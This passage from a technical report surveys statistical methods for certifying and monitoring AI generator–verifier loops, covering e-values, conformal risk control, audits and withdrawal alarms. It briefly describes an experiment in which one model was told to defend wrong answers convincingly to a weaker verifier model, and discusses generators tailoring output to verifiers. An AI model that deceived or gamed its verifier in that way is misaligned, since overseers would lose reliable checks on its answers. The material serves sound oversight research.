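A stricter threshold delays the problem but does not remove it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, compare the loop to a researcher who repeats an experiment until one result is significant. They prove a bound showing that if the system cannot solve a task and each round has at least a 1% chance of a false acceptance, whatever happened before, the system returns a wrong answer within 100 rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

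### Using labelled runs

Calibrating on the output of the complete loop, as described earlier, allows for a generator that adapts. It uses one label per run and typically one score threshold for all rounds. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut instead label the candidate from every round and compare each new candidate with candidates from the same round of past runs.

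The log consists of complete runs of q rounds each. For every round, it records the verifier's score and whether a slower, more reliable check found the candidate valid. The logged runs and the new run must all be independent draws from the same population. Within a run, the generator may use past verdicts in any way.

This handles the drift in the table. If wrong candidates tend to score highly in round 5, so do the logged ones from that round, so a high score there counts as weaker evidence that a candidate is correct.

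### An e-value as a bet

For each round, the method computes an e-value to measure the evidence against the hypothesis that the new candidate is wrong. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

An e-value can be read as the payout on a one-unit bet that the candidate is valid. If the candidate is wrong, the expected payout is at most one unit, so a large payout is evidence that the candidate is valid. By Markov's inequality, a wrong candidate produces a payout of 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

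The bet works as follows:

1. Take the N wrong candidates that the log contains for this round.
2. Mix the new candidate's score with theirs in random order.
3. The bettor sees the N + 1 scores but not which one is new, and divides one unit among them.
4. The bettor receives N + 1 times the amount placed on the new candidate.

If the new candidate is wrong, it is another draw from the same distribution as the N logged ones, so it is equally likely to be in any position and the average payout is at most 1. If it is valid, its score may stand out, and a good bettor will place more on it.

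The best strategy is to bet in proportion to each score's likelihood ratio, meaning how much more common that score is among valid candidates than among wrong ones. If the new candidate has ratio x and the logged wrong candidates have ratios that add up to X, the e-value is

E = (N + 1)·x / (x + X)

For example, suppose N = 59, X = 56 and the new score is 24 times as common among valid candidates as among wrong ones. Then E = 60 × 24 / 80 = 18. As the log grows, E would approach 24.

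In practice the bettor has to estimate the ratios from the log. The estimation must treat the new candidate like the others, so Hegazy and colleagues leave each candidate out when computing its own ratio. A poor estimate makes the bet less profitable, but the average payout for a wrong candidate still cannot exceed 1. The bettor can use scores from a few preceding rounds as well as the current one.

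### When to accept

With an e-value for every round, the system needs a rule for combining them. The online e-BH procedure, named after the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, gives each round s a share γ_s of the error budget, with all shares summing to 1. After round t, it accepts every candidate so far for which

E_s ≥ 1 / (α·γ_s·k_t)

where k_t is the largest number k such that at least k candidates pass when k takes the place of k_t. If there is no such number, it accepts nothing.

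Take three rounds with equal shares and α = 10%. The threshold is then 30/k, so the procedure accepts one candidate with an e-value of at least 30, two with at least 15 each, or three with at least 10 each. Suppose the e-values are 18, 4 and 16:

| After round | One of at least 30? | Two of at least 15? | Three of at least 10? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – | none |
| 2 | no | no | – | none |
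| 3 | no | yes (18 and 16) | no | candidates 1 and 3 |

The first candidate was not convincing enough by itself, but the procedure accepts it two rounds later together with the third.

The expected share of wrong candidates in the accepted set is at most α. An accepted wrong candidate from round s contributes 1/k_t to this share, and the procedure accepts it only if 1/k_t ≤ α·γ_s·E_s. Since E_s averages at most 1 for a wrong candidate, round s contributes at most α·γ_s on average, and these amounts add up to α. Averages can be added whether or not the rounds are independent, so the bound holds however the generator behaves within a run. It also holds at whatever round the system stops.

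If the system returns a single answer, the share is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of a false first acceptance. An abstention counts as 0, so this probability is H, not the error rate among answers. If the procedure accepts two candidates at once, as in the example, the system can return one of them at random and still have H ≤ 10%. The guarantee holds on average over possible logs, with no separate confidence level, and it does not limit how often the system abstains.

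Abstention can be a serious problem, because an e-value computed from a log of N runs cannot exceed N + 1. With 30 rounds, equal shares and α = 10%, a lone candidate needs an e-value of 300. A log of 199 runs allows at most 200, so the procedure can never accept a lone candidate. A better generator makes abstention more likely. If only 50 of the 199 logged candidates in each round are wrong, e-values cannot exceed 51, and the procedure needs at least six strong candidates before it accepts any.

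### Tuning the scale

Hegazy and colleagues make the system accept more often by multiplying all the shares γ_s by a scale μ greater than 1, which lowers every threshold. The proof above then gives only H ≤ μα, so they choose μ using a second set of labelled runs. The loss on each run is the highest fraction of wrong candidates in the accepted set at any point before the system stops.

This loss can rise and then fall as μ increases. Suppose a run uses the settings of the three-round example and stops at its first acceptance. The first candidate is valid and has an e-value of 12, the second is wrong and has an e-value of 30, and the third has a negligible e-value.

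| Scale μ | Threshold for one | Threshold for two | Accepted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | the wrong candidate | 1 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 10 | both | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 6 | the valid candidate | 0 |

At the largest scale, the system accepts the valid candidate in round 1 and stops before it sees the wrong one. Standard conformal risk control can fail here because it requires a loss that changes in only one direction as the scale increases. One repair is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that scale or any smaller one. But the run above would then count as a complete failure at μ = 2.5, even though the system made no mistake at that scale.

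Robust-core conformal risk control works with sets of scales instead:

1. Define the loss of a set on a run as the worst loss of any scale in the set. Adding a scale can never reduce it.
2. Imagine that the new run's losses are known. Start with the largest scale and work down, adding each scale to the set if the set's average loss over all n + 1 runs stays at or below α.
3. The new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α for every scale in the set.
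4. Since the new run's losses are in fact unknown, keep only the scales that would enter the set whatever those losses were. Use the largest of them, or accept nothing if there are none.

The paper carries out step 4 with a branching search, but a simple rule gives the same answer. Let B = (n + 1)α. The candidate is the largest scale whose losses on the n calibration runs total at most B. The procedure uses that scale if the total is also at most B − 1, and otherwise accepts nothing.

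The rule stops at a borderline scale because whether that scale enters the set depends on the new run. If the scale enters, the set's total already exceeds B − 1, so a loss of 1 on the new run would exclude every smaller scale.

With 100 calibration runs and α = 10%, B is 10.1. If the total losses from the largest scale down are 14, 12 and 9, the method uses the third scale. If they are 14, 10 and 3, it accepts nothing, despite the low loss at the third scale. An operator can't then delete the second scale and try again, because the guarantee requires the list of scales to be fixed in advance.

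Hegazy and colleagues tested the full procedure on a simulated search in which the verifier's reward gradually moves from the right target to a neighbouring wrong one. Each run had 50 rounds. They used 100 runs for the e-values and 500 for calibration, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

At α = 10%, the average error was 8.2% with robust-core calibration and 8.5% with the envelope. Robust-core came closer to the permitted error at higher limits, but the two differed little at low ones. The unscaled procedure stayed far below the limit, as expected, since a single candidate needed an e-value of 500 and the highest possible with the log was 101. The comparison measures only errors, not how often each method returned an answer.

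### The protein-design study

The more realistic test involves designing a protein around a motif, a short segment whose shape is fixed because it performs some function. A candidate counts as valid if some amino-acid sequence should fold into the proposed shape.

Two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, each ran the following loop for 30 rounds:

1. The generator proposes eight protein shapes.
2. A program called ProteinMPNN writes eight amino-acid sequences for each shape.
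3. ESMFold, a fast structure predictor, predicts how each sequence folds. The verifier's score rewards confident predictions that match the proposed shape and preserve the motif.
4. The best of the 64 results becomes the round's candidate. In the next round, four shapes continue from its half-finished state and four start afresh.

AlphaFold 3, a slower structure predictor, supplied the ground truth. A candidate was valid if AlphaFold 3 predicted its structure with high confidence and the prediction matched the motif to within 0.75 ångströms and the surrounding structure to within 1.5.

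Each generator produced 300 runs. For each run in turn, Hegazy and colleagues hid the labels, used 199 other runs for the e-values and the remaining 100 for calibration, and applied the stopping rule. They tried error limits from 5% to 20% and stopped after 1, 5 or 10 acceptances.

They plot the achieved error and the number of accepted designs but do not state values for either. The error rose with the permitted limit and hardly depended on the target number of designs. Raising either the limit or the target produced more accepted designs.

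The study doesn't compare the e-values with any other stopping rule, so it leaves open whether they do better than the much simpler method of calibrating one threshold on the loop's output. The log also takes a lot of compute, at 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions per generator. And because the ground truth is another computer prediction, any error AlphaFold 3 makes carries over into the certificate.

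### When new runs differ from the log

The 300 runs cover only ten design tasks, with 30 different protein lengths for each. Whenever the researchers tested a run, the other 299 included 29 runs on the same task. The results are good evidence about another run on one of those ten tasks, but little evidence about runs on a new task.

The same assumption fails if the operator updates the generator or the verifier, because a given score may then mean something different. The method permits any amount of learning within a run, but the assumption also fails if the generator keeps a memory between runs or trains on verdicts from earlier runs, because later runs then differ from the logged ones.

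Even a small share of unfamiliar runs can nearly double the bound on H. Suppose 95% of new runs come from the logged population, for which H is at most 5%, and the other 5% are of a kind missing from the log. The system could return a wrong answer on every run of that kind, so the best overall bound is 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%.

Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Reweighting the log is a known way to handle a change in the population, but nobody has yet combined it with robust-core calibration.

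Cho and Sun add some caution by comparing each new score only with a pool of high-scoring failures. Their method converts the score's rank in this pool into a bet and reinvests the winnings from round to round. It releases the current candidate once the capital reaches 1/α, so several moderately good scores can together trigger a release. In their tests on MBPP+ programming problems, the method released wrong candidates prematurely less often than rules based on confidence or on scores that had stopped changing.

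The guarantee requires that, after any history, failures on unsolvable tasks score no better than the failures in the pool. It also does not cover all of H. It limits how often the system returns any answer on tasks it cannot solve, but not how often it returns an early wrong answer on a task it could have solved later.

### Checks that work after any history

An operator doesn't need the log if the verifier's checks have a known chance of catching an error no matter what the generator has learned. Interactive proofs, studied in theoretical computer science, rely on such checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to a person who questions a language model about a claim.

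Their main example is a conference schedule that the model labels conflict-free. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap, then draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule violates at least one, the check exposes the problem with probability at least 1/100. The model can't reduce this chance, because the schedule was fixed before the draw.

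Let d be the minimum chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and g the minimum chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − gd, whatever happened in earlier checks. If acceptance requires n passed checks, a false claim is accepted with probability at most (1 − gd)^n.

This is also a bet, in which each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − gd) and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/α. If the claim is false, the evidence cannot grow on average. So by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of bets, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

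The number of passed checks required depends mainly on d. With d = 1/100, g = 0.9 and α = 5%, the organiser needs 332. If only one question in five is random and the others follow up on the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Long reviews also put true claims at greater risk of rejection, because a single mistake by the organiser can be enough to cause one. Even if the model answers every question correctly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is only 0.9^332, which is practically zero.

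Other tasks have much stronger checks. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a verifier can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product with probability at least 1/2. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with a single full recalculation, using assumed figures for how reliably a person works. The five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The recalculation would be exact if done correctly, but a person is more likely to make a mistake in it, so the upper bound on false acceptance rises to 6.2%.

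The theorem covers one fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. An operator can cover a loop with revisions by treating each review as one verdict. If the limit on false acceptance holds after any history, including earlier reviews, then H is at most q times that limit by Soh and Lim's lemma. Keeping H ≤ 5% over ten rounds therefore requires a limit of 0.5% per review, which takes eight matrix checks instead of five when g = 0.99.

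Few questions in ordinary language have checks like these. A general-purpose judge has no known d, and high average accuracy does not establish one.

### Hiding the verifier's reasoning

Another approach is to give the generator less to learn from. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, propose prover–verifier deliberation, in which one language model defends an answer to a multiple-choice question and a second model questions it:

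1. The first model chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The second model accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the first model defends the claim or changes its answer.
4. The system reports the answer only if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it.

The two models keep separate conversation histories, so the first has no access to the second's private reasoning. Sedoc and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for the first model to tailor its answers to the verifier. They claim no formal guarantee, and they assume that the first model honestly defends its best answer.

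All the rates used here come from Zhang and colleagues, who report how often the second model accepted right and wrong initial answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a harder academic test than GPQA.

| Questions and models | ε_fp | c | H | A | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% | 3.5% | 45% | 6.5% |
| GPQA, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% | 1.0% | 57% | 2.4% |
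| HLE, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% | 26% | 69% | 85% |
| HLE, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% | 21% | 48% | 41% |

On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence of correctness. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Results for the same pair also vary between papers. On GPQA, *Trust but Verify* reports that 10% or 16% of the answers given were wrong, depending on the verifier's prompt, compared with 6.5% in the table.

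Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of these answers (6%). When they added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Both figures are below the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, though the 15% comes from only 47 wrong answers. They are probably lower because honest mistakes occur on hard questions, where Haiku is weak too, while some planted mistakes are on easy questions. A test with planted mistakes could therefore make a verifier look safer than it is.

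None of these experiments isolates the effect of hiding the reasoning. In the closest comparison, a single model played both roles in one response, and the accuracy gap between reported and withheld answers shrank from about 29 percentage points to 14. But that version also removed the second model, which could explain the change by itself.

Keeping separate histories requires little computation. A single attempt takes about three to six model calls, although a version with up to six attempts averaged 29. Even with separate histories, the first model learns from every challenge which claim the verifier found weakest. When the system retries after a rejection, it also gives the first model a summary of the failed attempts.

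An operator can remove this feedback completely by resampling from the original prompt after every rejection. The candidates are then independent given the task, and H ≤ q·w holds, but the generator can no longer improve between rounds.

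## Issuing a certificate and keeping it valid

Suppose a team wants a certificate for a coding assistant that writes up to four programs per task and returns the first one that passes its tests. After each rejection it samples again from the same prompt, so the candidates are independent given the task. The team wants 95% confidence that both H is at most 5% and A is at most 30%.

### A certificate from start to finish

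1. The team draws 1,000 tasks at random from the requests the assistant serves and generates one program for each. The tests accept 400 programs. An expert labels these 400 and finds that 6 are wrong.
2. The exact binomial bound for 6 out of 1,000 gives w ≤ 1.18% with 95% confidence. The denominator is 1,000 because w is the probability that a fresh candidate is both wrong and accepted. Since H ≤ q·w for independent candidates, H is at most 4.7% at q = 4.
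3. The team runs the complete loop on another 1,000 tasks, and it abstains on 250. This gives A ≤ 27.4% with 95% confidence. Nobody has to label anything in this step.

For 95% confidence in both bounds together, the team has to divide δ = 5% between them:

| | Each bound at 95% | Equal split (97.5% each) | Uneven split (96% for H, 99% for A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.18% | 1.30% | 1.22% |
| H at q = 4 | 4.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
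| A | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |

The equal split misses the 5% limit and the uneven one meets it. The bound on A hardly changes because it is based on 250 abstentions, while the bound on H is based on only six errors. The team has to choose the split before it sees the counts.

With the uneven split, the certificate could read:

- With 95% confidence, H is at most 4.9% and A is at most 28.3%, on average over tasks from the sampled population.
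- The system consists of a named version of the generator, its prompt and sampling temperature, a named version of the test suite, and a budget of four rounds. The generator receives no information about earlier attempts.
- The evidence is 6 wrong acceptances among 1,000 first candidates and 250 abstentions in 1,000 runs, on tasks drawn independently between two stated dates.
- A program counts as correct if it meets the written specification in the judgment of a named expert. The bounds assume that these judgments are right.
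- The certificate makes no claim about any single task or type of task.

Two further bounds follow directly. The system returns a valid answer on at least 66.8% of tasks, and at most 4.9/71.7, or 6.8%, of its answers are wrong. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which covers monitoring models as their data change, also bounds this error as a ratio of wrong answers to answers given.

A team that cannot get 400 labels can write w as the acceptance rate times the error rate among accepted candidates, and bound each factor at δ/2. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses this kind of product to bound how many relevant items a search misses. Only the error rate among accepted candidates needs labels. If the expert labelled a random 200 of the 400 accepted programs and found 3 wrong, the bound on H alone would rise from 4.7% to about 7.5%.

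### Testing the whole system

The team ran the loop on 1,000 tasks to measure abstention, so it could also have labelled the 750 answers that came back. Suppose 16 of them are wrong. The two methods then compare as follows, with the same uneven split of δ:

| | First candidates, then q·w | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels | 400 | 750 |
| Bound on H | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Bound on A | 28.3% | 28.3% |
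| Bound on error among answers | 6.8% | 3.5% |

The whole-system test also gives a tighter bound for the same number of labels. With 400 labels the team could cover about 533 runs, and 9 wrong answers among them would give H ≤ 3.0%. The bound q·w is looser because it counts four rounds for every run, although many runs end after one or two. The two methods give about the same bound per label only when the verifier rarely accepts anything, because nearly all runs then use all four rounds.

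Testing the whole system is simpler too. It does not require independent candidates, so it remains valid if the generator sees its earlier failures or the verifier makes the same mistake repeatedly. For one fixed system and one population of tasks, it should be the default.

The number of labels depends mainly on how far the true error lies below the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate it for the error among answers, with a limit of 10% and 95% confidence. For an 80% chance of getting the certificate, an operator needs this many labelled answers:

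| Certificates issued together | True error | Labelled answers for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Certifying fifty types of task separately takes 22,500 labels in total, or 450 per type, which is only two and a half times as many as a single certificate needs. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, the number of labels needed rises thirtyfold. Priye and colleagues also say that the operator must settle the score, the division into types, the order in which it will test thresholds, and the population before drawing the sample.

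### When component measurements are worth their cost

One measurement of w gives a bound on H at every budget q. The same six errors give H ≤ 2.4% at q = 2 and H ≤ 9.4% at q = 8, and the operator can choose q afterwards without dividing δ. The advantage over a whole-system test is limited, because a test at the largest budget of interest also supplies data for all the smaller ones. A run with a budget of two, for example, is the same as a longer run cut off after its second round. Bounding H at several budgets from a whole-system test does, however, require dividing δ.

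Component measurements matter more for guarantees about individual tasks. To show by direct testing that H is at most 5% on one task, an operator would need 59 independent runs of that task without a wrong answer, and another 59 for each additional task. If the verifier uses a check that catches any wrong candidate with a known probability, such as multiplying matrices by a random vector, Soh and Lim's lemma gives a bound on every task without labels.

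Having the expert label all 1,000 first candidates, including the rejected ones, can also help when the verifier changes often, because the team can run a new test suite on the stored programs and count its errors without new labels. Choosing among five suites requires dividing δ by five, so six errors would give w ≤ 1.45% instead of 1.18%. The stored programs stop being useful once the generator changes, because a new generator makes different mistakes.

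### Audits of a system in use

A certificate describes the system and tasks as they were when the team drew its sample. An operator can check whether it still holds by auditing a random share of the returned answers and a smaller share of the rejected candidates.

Errors among the returned answers show whether H has risen. Rejected candidates help explain a rise in abstention. If few of them are valid, the tasks have probably become harder, but if many are valid, the verifier is too strict. Users would seldom report an overly strict verifier because they never see the rejected candidates. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) also checks random samples of both returned answers and rejected candidates, and bounds the errors in each group.

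The operator may vary the probability of an audit, provided that they record the probability used for each output and weight the result by the inverse of that probability. If the operator audits long programs with probability 20% and short ones with probability 5%, each error found in a long program counts as 5 errors and each one in a short program counts as 20.

Language-model judges can reduce the number of human labels needed without weakening the guarantee. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), judges score every output and humans label a random 5–15%. The estimate is valid because the outputs humans label are chosen at random, and good judges only make it more precise. In simulations, the method remained valid even when the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.82, and when all the judges were misled on the same 8%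 of cases.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses audits to correct errors as well as count them. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest, and fixes any errors. The aim is that at most a fraction α of the AI's errors escape review.

The threshold moves only when the expert finds an error. With α = 20%, γ = 5% and a step size of 0.01, an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.002, and an error found by a random check raises it by 0.15. The increase is much larger because each error found at a 5% checking rate represents about twenty errors.

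Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected fraction of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/0.01 + 1/0.05) divided by the expected number of errors. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it covers a generator that learns from the audits. The bound is 12 percentage points at 1,000 expected errors and 1.2 points at 10,000. At an error rate of 10%, reaching 10,000 errors takes 100,000 decisions. The method therefore suits systems that err often, because its guarantee is weak when errors are rare.

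### Why repeated looks need a different bound

An ordinary confidence bound is correct for a sample size that the operator fixed in advance. But an operator who monitors a system checks the data repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of drawing a wrong conclusion.

The earlier table for certifying ε_fp ≤ 0.5% lists three tests, on 598, 947 and 1,258 wrong candidates. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, each test passes with probability 5%, but an operator who tries them in turn and stops at the first pass gets a certificate 9.4% of the time. If the operator keeps checking indefinitely, an ordinary bound will almost certainly be wrong at some point.

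Betting solves this problem, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that a fair or losing bet ever reaches a given sum. The team could use the following alarm for its certificate of H ≤ 4.9%:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Audit a random sample of runs. Multiply the capital by 1.951 if the run returned a wrong answer, and by 0.951 if it returned a valid one or abstained.
3. Withdraw the certificate if the capital ever reaches 20.

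If H is 4.9%, the capital stays the same on average, and if H is lower, it shrinks. So as long as the certificate is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it. If H rises to 10%, the alarm goes off after about 140 audited runs, and at 20% after about 32, with no labels needed for abstentions.

This alarm is slow to go off after a long period of low H. After 1,000 audited runs at H = 2%, the capital is so small that if H jumped to 10%, the alarm would take about 1,800 more runs to go off. Restarting the bet each month avoids this but requires dividing δ among the months. With twelve restarts, the capital has to reach 240, which takes about 250 runs at H = 10%.

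### Conformal Selective Acting

The same kind of bet can be used to decide which answers to release. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. A contract limits errors to 5% of released answers, and the hospital has to stay within that limit continuously, not just on average over a quarter.

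Their paper uses "verifier" to mean a fixed rule, such as a dosage check or a comparison with an answer key, and counts an answer as wrong exactly when it fails the rule. In this report's terms, that rule is the ground truth, and the verifier is a confidence score and its threshold, which determine whether an answer is released. In most experiments, the score is the share of five sampled answers that agree.

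The method works as follows:

1. Choose m thresholds for the score, a limit α on the error among released answers, and δ. Give each threshold a capital of 1.
2. Generate an answer. Release it if its score passes the most lenient threshold certified so far, and otherwise abstain.
3. Apply the rule to the answer, whether or not the system released it.
4. For every threshold that would have released the answer, multiply the capital by 1 + λα if the answer is right and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it is wrong. The stake λ depends only on earlier results.
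5. Certify any threshold whose capital reaches 2m/δ, and use the most lenient one from the next answer on.

With α = 20%, λ = 0.5, 15 thresholds and δ = 10%, a right answer multiplies the capital by 1.1, a wrong one multiplies it by 0.6, and certification requires a capital of 300. Certifying a threshold takes about 88 passing answers if 5% of them are wrong, and about 1,300 if 15% are wrong. If 20% or more are wrong, the capital does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300 for each threshold.

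Step 3 matters because the system must check answers it withheld to establish that a more lenient threshold would be safe. If it checked only released answers, it could never loosen the threshold.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ (80% at δ = 10%), that the error among released answers never exceeds α plus a margin. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers released. The theorem does not specify the margin's constants, so an operator cannot calculate the limit for the first few hundred answers.

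The guarantee covers only errors that the rule detects, so a dosage check does not guard against a wrong diagnosis. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect verifiers as an open problem. In one simulation, they flipped up to 20% of the rule's verdicts and the error stayed below the limit. However, their theory then covers error measured by the altered verdicts, not by the true ones.

The model and the score have to stay fixed while the system handles an answer, though they may change before the next one. Tightening the threshold must also never increase the error among answers. The ten-candidate table in the section on thresholds breaks this condition, and calibrating the score on separate data is meant to restore it.

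The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so a safe threshold must remain safe. In a test with a mathematics model that kept training, the estimated safe limit dropped at three of seven updates. A second version discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again, which takes about 100 to 400 answers each time. An operator whose model changes every week would need this version.

#### The experiments

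Khosravi and Huo tested the basic version on eight sets of questions. The table gives five of them, with Learn-then-Test for comparison:

| Questions | Limit | Error when answering everything | Error among answers | Share answered | Share answered by Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 20% | 31.5% | 11.4% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 20% | 23.9% | 15.1% | 63.5% | 0% |
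| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 20% | 21.0% | 6.7% | 28.9% | 66.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 5% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 71.7% | 9.0% |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 25% | 34.0% | 20.3% | 49.8% | 15.0% |

The paper reports no violations in 480 simulated streams across all eight sets and six limits. Conformal Selective Acting usually answered more questions than Learn-then-Test, but on MedNLI it answered fewer than half as many.

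The 480 streams contain much less evidence than they appear to, because each one replays the same test questions 30 times in shuffled order. The 1,018 MedQA questions, for example, become a stream of 30,540. Conformal Selective Acting also receives the correct result for every question in the stream, while Learn-then-Test sets its threshold once.

A more realistic test had five trials with four models, which continued training between batches of questions and generated 10,300 new answers. The researchers again replayed these and found no violations in 100 replays at the main limits. However, the mathematics model, with a limit of 40%, had a running error that reached 57.7% in at least one replay, even after they excluded the first 500 releases. They did not count this as a violation because they allowed for the theorem's margin, while in other tables they count any rise above α.

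The method was also tested on questions in 16 unfavourable orders, for example with the easy ones first. It had no violations in 160 streams, but for nine of the 16 orders it released nothing.

#### Checking only a random subset

When each check is expensive, the operator can apply the rule to a random fraction π of the answers. Each result then counts 1/π times as much, so the stakes must be smaller to keep one bad result from making the capital negative. The bet remains fair, but certification takes about 1/π times as long.

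Khosravi and Huo tested this on 200 mathematics problems with a limit of 40% and streams of 2,000 answers:

| Share checked | Checks | Answers before first certificate | Share answered | Error among answers | Streams with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 405 | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
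| 10% | 199 | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

The delay matched the theory, and the average error stayed well below the limit. But six of the 20 streams had a violation at the two lowest checking rates. If δ was 10%, as in the main experiments, the theorem allows failure in up to 20% of streams, and six out of 20 could be due to chance. An operator who needs the error to stay under 40% at all times should test this variant on longer streams before relying on it.

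### Changes that void a certificate

An alarm detects a problem only after some wrong answers have gone out. Certain changes void a certificate immediately, because the old sample no longer describes the system:

| Change | Why the old bounds no longer apply | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New generator, or further training of the old one | Its errors may pass the verifier more often, as Iyengar found for stronger models. | Everything |
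| New prompt or sampling temperature | Both ρ and the kinds of error can change. | Everything |
| New mix of tasks | H and A are averages over the old mix, and a judge's accuracy can depend on difficulty. | Everything, or reweight if each task type has its own bounds |
| New verifier version or threshold | It accepts different candidates. | Run it on the stored candidates and label any newly accepted ones, then measure A again |
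| Feedback after a rejection | Later candidates depend on earlier verdicts, so q·w no longer bounds H. | Test the whole system |

Some of these changes are easy to miss. A model provider may update the judge without changing its name, or a developer may add the last error message to the prompt, which introduces feedback. The operator should record exact versions and pause the certificate when one changes.

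Changing only the budget is less serious. w still holds, so the operator can multiply it by the new q. However, a smaller budget raises abstention and requires a new bound on A.

### Questions to ask about someone else's certificate

Certificates differ in which error rate they bound. On MedQA, Khosravi and Huo ran an earlier method designed to limit errors over all questions. Its error rate was 12.8% over all questions and 20.6% among the answers it released. Other certificates limit the fraction of errors that escape an audit. If an AI errs on 40% of decisions and 5% of those errors escape, 2% of all decisions are errors that the audit misses.

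An overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across individual categories, so someone who relies on one category needs the figure for that category.

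The abstention rate reported for a system that makes one attempt per task can be checked against a minimum. If the system would be wrong on a share μ of tasks when it answers everything, and it claims an error rate of at most α among its answers, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the tasks. With μ = 30% and α = 10%, the minimum is 22%, even for a verifier that rejects only wrong answers. If the reported abstention rate is lower, one of the figures is wrong or refers to different tasks. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this minimum to eight datasets and finds that seven require some abstention at α = 10%.

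If a language model supplies the labels, the bound applies to how often outputs disagree with that model's verdicts, which may differ from how often they are wrong. Human labels can be wrong too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that one label per output generally cannot determine accuracy if the labellers' reliability is unknown. Repeated or adjudicated labels can be used to estimate that reliability. If the expert in the worked example overlooks one wrong program in five, the bound on H rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

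A bound of the form q·w assumes that candidates are independent given the task, and multiplying the error rates of several checks assumes that the checks err independently. A whole-system test needs neither assumption, but its runs must be independent, with one per task. It also matters how many times the issuer looked at the data or tried other settings before the certificate passed.
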